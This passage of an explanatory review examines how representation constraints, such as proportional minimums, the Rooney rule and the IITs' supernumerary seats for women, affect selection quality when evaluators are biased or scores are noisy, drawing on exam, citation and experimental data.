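Equal selection rates more than double average merit here by giving the noisier group fewer places. A minimum for that group, as in the proportional rule, would have no effect because the group is already far over-represented.

The result reverses for an evaluator who knows how noisy the scores are. In the example, a score 2 standard deviations above average suggests a merit only 0.2 above average in the noisier group, but 1.9 in the other. An evaluator who allows for this takes almost nobody from the noisier group when places are scarce. Equal selection rates would help that group but lower average merit, from 1.47 to 1.25 in the table. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on this loss in *On Fair Selection in the Presence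 of Implicit and Differential Variance*, an extended version of the paper. They advise policymakers to find out which kind of evaluator they have before choosing a rule.

The benefit is also less certain when a second round follows. If interviews reveal everyone's true merit, equal rates at the shortlisting stage improve the final selection when the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of places, or when it includes more than half of the applicants. For shortlists between these lengths, equal rates can lower the quality of the final selection. In the 2020 paper's numerical examples, the losses were no more than 2%, while the gains reached 40%.

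Emelianov and colleagues also used the Indian entrance exam data, treating the real scores as true merit and adding artificial errors. When the women's scores were much noisier than the men's, equal selection rates raised average merit by up to about 30%. When the two noise levels were close and few candidates got in, equal selection rates lowered average merit by about 2%, because more men than women in the data have very high scores. This difference violates the assumption of equal merit distributions, on which the proportional rule also depends.

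Even when a quota helps with noise, it can't recover all the lost utility. The positive result of Mehrotra and colleagues extends to any distortion that preserves the order within each group, as a bias factor does, but noise changes that order. In the example above, the top tenth of the noisier group by score has an average merit of 0.55, compared with 1.75 for the group's true top tenth.

This problem arises even when both groups' scores are equally noisy. Its size can be estimated from Sandström and Thelwall's correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between grant reviewers. If the reviewers' errors are independent and equally large, the top tenth of proposals by one reviewer's score would average between 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 1.75 for the real top tenth. With equal noise and no bias, both groups would have the same selection rate in a large pool,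 so a proportional rule would recover almost none of this loss.

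## Tests on exam and citation data, and settings beyond the model

The guarantee for the proportional rule assumes that merit is uniformly distributed and that its distribution is the same in both groups. To see what happens when neither assumption holds, Celis and colleagues ran simulations with scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), which are very selective engineering schools. About a quarter of the 384,977 candidates were women. Men averaged 30.79 points and women 21.24, with standard deviations of 51.80 and 39.27.

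### A biased employer and real exam scores

Celis and colleagues fitted a distribution to each group's scores and treated draws from it as true merit. In each trial, 1,000 people apply to an employer who ranks the top 100. Women make up a half, a third or a quarter of the applicants, and the employer multiplies the women's scores by a β of 1/4, 1/2 or 1. For each combination, Celis and colleagues raised the minimum share of women in every top k from zero to a half. They calculated utility with the logarithmic discount and averaged it over 5,000 trials.

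When the employer was biased, the best minimum brought the ranking close to the highest possible latent utility. The exact level mattered little, since minimums up to women's share of the applicants improved on having no rule. When the employer was unbiased (β = 1), a minimum lowered latent utility only slightly unless it was very high. The results were similar when order didn't count.

A second test measured merit by researchers' total citations, using the Semantic Scholar corpus of about 47 million papers. About 9 million authors, 43% of them women, had first names clear enough to infer their gender. The citation totals roughly followed a log-normal curve, in which a few people have far more than the rest. The simulation again used 1,000 applicants and 100 places, without a discount, and gave similar results.

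Both simulations impose a bias and then correct it. They test whether the rule still works when merit is distributed differently, but they can't show whether real employers undervalue women by a constant factor. They also preserve the order within each group, which noisy scores would disrupt.

The exam simulation shows that the two groups' score distributions need not be identical. Celis and colleagues call them very similar because they differ in less than 8% of their mass. But they could still differ substantially at the very top, and only 2% to 3% of candidates get into an IIT. In 2011, women were 23% of those who took the exam but less than 10% of those admitted.

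### Where the proportional rule overshoots

Another simulation models admission to the IITs. Celis and colleagues argue that exam scores underrate women because girls in India face more obstacles at school, so a woman should do better after admission than a man with the same score. If the scores measured potential correctly, any rule that admitted more women would lower the students' average potential. To model the bias, they add 105 to each woman's score, multiply by about 1.076 and subtract 105. A woman who scored 170 then has a true merit of about 191, and the women's average equals the men's.

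The simulation fills 10,000 places using the original scores. Without a minimum, women get about 10% of the places. Minimums from 11% to 19.4% raise the average merit of the students, and 15% raises it most. The proportional rule would require about 25%, which lowers average merit.

This is probably because the rescaling equalises the averages but not the spreads. The women's standard deviation rises only to about 42, while the men's is 52, so men remain over-represented among the highest scores. At the best minimum, about 1.5% of the women and 3% of the men get in. Raising the minimum from 15% to 25% would replace about 1,000 men with women whose merit is lower even after the correction.

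As with uniform merit, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best share. A proportional minimum is ten percentage points too high, and without a rule women's share is about five points too low, so the proportional rule probably causes several times the loss that the bias does. Both losses are small. If scores above the cut-off of about 170 thin out exponentially towards the maximum of 424, even the best minimum raises the average score by less than one point.

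A proportional minimum did no such harm in the employer simulation, where the bias was much stronger. An employer who halves women's scores loses so much merit that a minimum somewhat above the ideal is still better than none. In the admissions simulation, the bias lowers the shifted scores by only about 7%. So when merit is unequally distributed, an estimate of β does help determine whether the proportional rule is better than no rule.

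### The extra seats for women

In 2018, the IITs began adding "supernumerary" seats for women, initially to raise women's share of every course to at least 14%. Suppose a course has 100 seats and usually admits 8 women. The scheme adds 7 seats, reserves 15 of the 107 for women and leaves 92 open to everyone, as many as men held before. Under the rules in *Joint Seat Allocation 2018* (2019), a reserved seat stays empty if no eligible woman takes it.

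Celis and colleagues compared this scheme with a representation constraint that admits the same number of students, and found that the constraint always gave a higher average utility. The comparison is hard to interpret because, for any share of women, both methods reserve the same number of places and leave the same number open. In a single pooled admission, they would therefore admit the same people. Celis and colleagues attribute the difference to order, since the seat scheme can put all the women at the bottom of the ranking, but order doesn't affect the average merit of an admitted class. They also caution that the IITs did not design the scheme to maximise average merit, so its lower average is unsurprising.

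The share of women at the IITs has more than doubled since the scheme began. It was 8% beforehand, according to The Wire Science's *What Effect Has the IIT Supernumerary Scheme Had?*, and stayed between 19% and 21% over the six years to 2025, according to Madhyamam's *Women's representation at IITs stagnant at 20% despite supernumerary seats*. The Life of Science's *Seven years later* (2025) describes women as far more visible on campus and quotes a computer science student who says the change helped her feel at home.

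Grades could help to answer the separate question of whether the exam underrates women. The Wire Science reports that, as of 2012, the median grade of women at IIT Delhi was nearly one point higher than men's. This fits the assumption in the simulation, although differences in the courses men and women take could also explain it. These women were admitted before the scheme existed, so their grades can't show how women admitted through the extra seats have done.

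### Bias that shrinks with experience

The results so far concern a single decision. An employer who hires repeatedly may discover that they have been underrating a group. In *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias*, Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020) model a committee whose β varies randomly from round to round, with an average of a/(a + b). After each round, the committee learns the total latent utility of its shortlist. It then multiplies a by the ratio of this total to the total it expected, while b stays fixed.

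Suppose a and b are both 2 and β in the first round is 1/2. The committee shortlists three people, each with a latent utility of 8, and one of them is from the affected group. It expects a total of 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 but gets 24, so a rises to 2.4 and the average β rises from 0.5 to about 0.55. If all three had come from the unaffected group, the committee would have expected 24 and learned nothing about β.

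A biased committee with many applicants can nearly always fill its shortlist from the unaffected group. For uniform merit and large enough pools, Celis and colleagues prove that after t rounds without a rule, the expected β has risen by at most a constant times

t · ln(n)/(n · (1 − α)),

where n is the number of applicants and α the affected group's share of them. This shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the committee must include at least ℓ affected candidates among its k finalists, the expected β is at least

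[1 − (1 − B)/(1 + C·t·α/(k − ℓ + 1))] · (1 − e^(−t·α/16)),

where B is the expected β at the start and C is a constant. The number of applicants doesn't appear in this formula, so a large pool no longer prevents learning.

The model assumes that affected candidates never turn out worse than expected, so the committee's average β can't fall. A committee that resented the rule, or judged the whole group by one disappointing hire, would not fit the model.

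Celis and colleagues also ran an experiment with 76 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each of 25 rounds, participants saw 50 red and 50 blue numbered tiles and chose ten. The tiles' true values ranged from 0 to 100. The numbers shown on red tiles were close to their true values, but those on blue tiles were only about two-thirds of their true values. Participants earned more for choosing tiles with high true values, which they saw after each round. Thirty-nine participants, selected at random, had to choose at least one blue tile each time.

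In the last 15 rounds, people under this rule chose an average of 4.0 blue tiles and the others chose 2.5, while the ideal number was about five. Excluding the compulsory tile, the averages were 3.0 and 2.5. The paper reports a t-statistic of 8.2 for this difference, but its means and standard deviations imply a value of about 3. Even the lower value assumes that repeated choices by the same person are independent, although Celis and colleagues say that a model that accounted for the repetition gave similar results.

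Participants under the rule became more willing to choose blue tiles, but their selections did not improve. They achieved 87% of the value of the best strategy, compared with 89% for participants without the rule. Taking the ten highest numbers on display, nearly all of them red, would have achieved about 94%. Celis and colleagues point out that people may trust their own impressions of a candidate more than they would a number on a tile, which would make real biases harder to correct.

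### Several institutions and first choices

In university admissions, it matters where candidates get in as well as whether they do. Celis, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases*, study a central body that takes candidates in order of observed utility and gives each one their favourite institution among those that still have places. Bias pushes affected candidates down this order, so their turn comes later.

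An overall minimum for the group doesn't solve this. Suppose two groups of 100 people compete for 50 places at a popular university and 50 at a less popular one. Merit is uniform, β is 1/2, and half of all places must go to the affected group. The best 50 people in each group get in. But all the admitted candidates from the unaffected group have observed utilities above about 0.5, and those from the affected group fall below that, so the unaffected candidates choose first and take every place at the popular university.

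Celis and colleagues instead divide each institution's places between the groups in proportion to their size and run the procedure separately for each group. In the example, each group gets 25 places at each university. They prove that for large institutions this makes the groups' chances of getting their first choice nearly equal and recovers nearly all the latent utility, for any β. The result holds for any distribution of merit and preferences, provided it is the same in both groups. For p institutions of equal size and K places in total, the bound on the error in equalising first choices shrinks roughly like p²/√K. Ignoring constants, the bound for 33 institutions is informative only when there are more than a million places.

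The simulations are therefore more informative for realistic numbers. They use the 2009 exam scores and the 33 most sought-after combinations of subject and institute. The data did not include candidates' preferences, so Celis and colleagues generated them as random variations on a common ranking. They measured the share of candidates in each group who got their first choice and divided the lower share by the higher. This ratio was at least 0.9 with places divided at each institution and at most 0.5 with overall group minimums, whether they grouped candidates by gender or by official birth category. When candidates mostly agreed on which courses were best, as Celis and colleagues think IIT applicants do, the overall minimums were no better than no rule.

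Another simulation used artificial data and gave the two groups different preferences. Dividing places at each institution still kept the ratio at 0.75 or above when β was 1/4. The IITs' seat scheme also works course by course, so it resembles the approach that did better here.

### Candidates who expect less from a place

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, consider a selection with an unbiased evaluator. Merit depends on effort, and members of the affected group make less effort because they expect to gain less from being selected, for example because of lower pay. The model multiplies the value they put on a place by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. In a very large pool, a single level of effort t secures a place. People who value a place at more than t make that effort, and everyone else makes none.

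Let α again be the affected group's share of the pool and c the fraction of all candidates selected. If the unaffected group's valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, the affected group's selection rate divided by the other group's is

(ρ·(1 − α) + α + c − 1)/(α·(1 − ρ) + c·ρ),

or zero if ρ is below 1 − c/(1 − α). With groups of equal size and one place for every ten people, a ρ of 0.9 already reduces this ratio to 0.36. At 0.8 or below, nobody in the affected group tries.

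Celis and colleagues applied the formula to the 2024 IIT entrance exam, in which 28.9% of men and 19.4% of women qualified. This gives a ρ of about 0.88 if differences in perceived value explain the whole gap. Unequal schooling or a biased exam could produce the same gap, so the figure illustrates the model and doesn't measure women's expectations.

Choosing the same fraction of each group equalises representation here too, but there is no hidden merit to recover. It changes whom people compete against, and therefore how hard they have to work. The effect on merit can be calculated from the paper's formulas. With ρ at 0.9, everyone needs an effort of about 0.85 to win a place if the groups compete together. If they compete separately, unaffected candidates need 0.90 and affected ones 0.81, so the average merit of those selected hardly changes. With ρ at 0.5, separate competitions lower average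 merit from 0.80 to about 0.68.

### Two evaluators who partly agree

Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, return to biased evaluators but have two institutions that score candidates differently. Each candidate has two independent qualities. The first institution, which all candidates prefer, scores them on the first quality only. The second gives the first quality a weight of γ and the second quality a weight of 1 − γ. Both institutions multiply the scores of candidates affected by the bias by β.

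In their worked example, the groups are equal in size, β is 0.85 and each of the two institutions has places for a tenth of all candidates. If both institutions use the same criterion (γ = 1), affected candidates are 0.51 times as likely as others to get a place somewhere. This ratio falls to 0.33 when γ is 0.4, and the paper's formula gives 0.22 when the criteria are unrelated.

Here, a second, independent opinion hurts people whom the first institution undervalued, because a bias factor does the most damage near the top of a ranking. Two institutions with the same criterion together take the best fifth of a single list. With unrelated criteria, each takes roughly the best tenth of its own list, where fewer affected candidates remain after the bias lowers their scores. Kumar and Vishnoi prove that agreement between the institutions' criteria helps when the bias is mild enough for the preferred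 institution to admit some affected candidates and there are places for fewer than half of all candidates. Under stronger bias, the effect can reverse.

They suggest common score sheets or shared scoring models to make evaluations more similar. Dividing each institution's places in proportion to group size would equalise representation at any level of bias or agreement.

### What the employer does with the list

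A university that fills its places by one of these rules has made its decision, but an employer with a ranked list of applicants still has to choose whom to interview and hire. Celis and colleagues therefore describe their constraints as a single step that needs to be evaluated as part of the whole hiring process. The constraints can only help if the employer sincerely intends to use the list, because a manager biased against a group can still decline to hire any of its members, however highly they rank.
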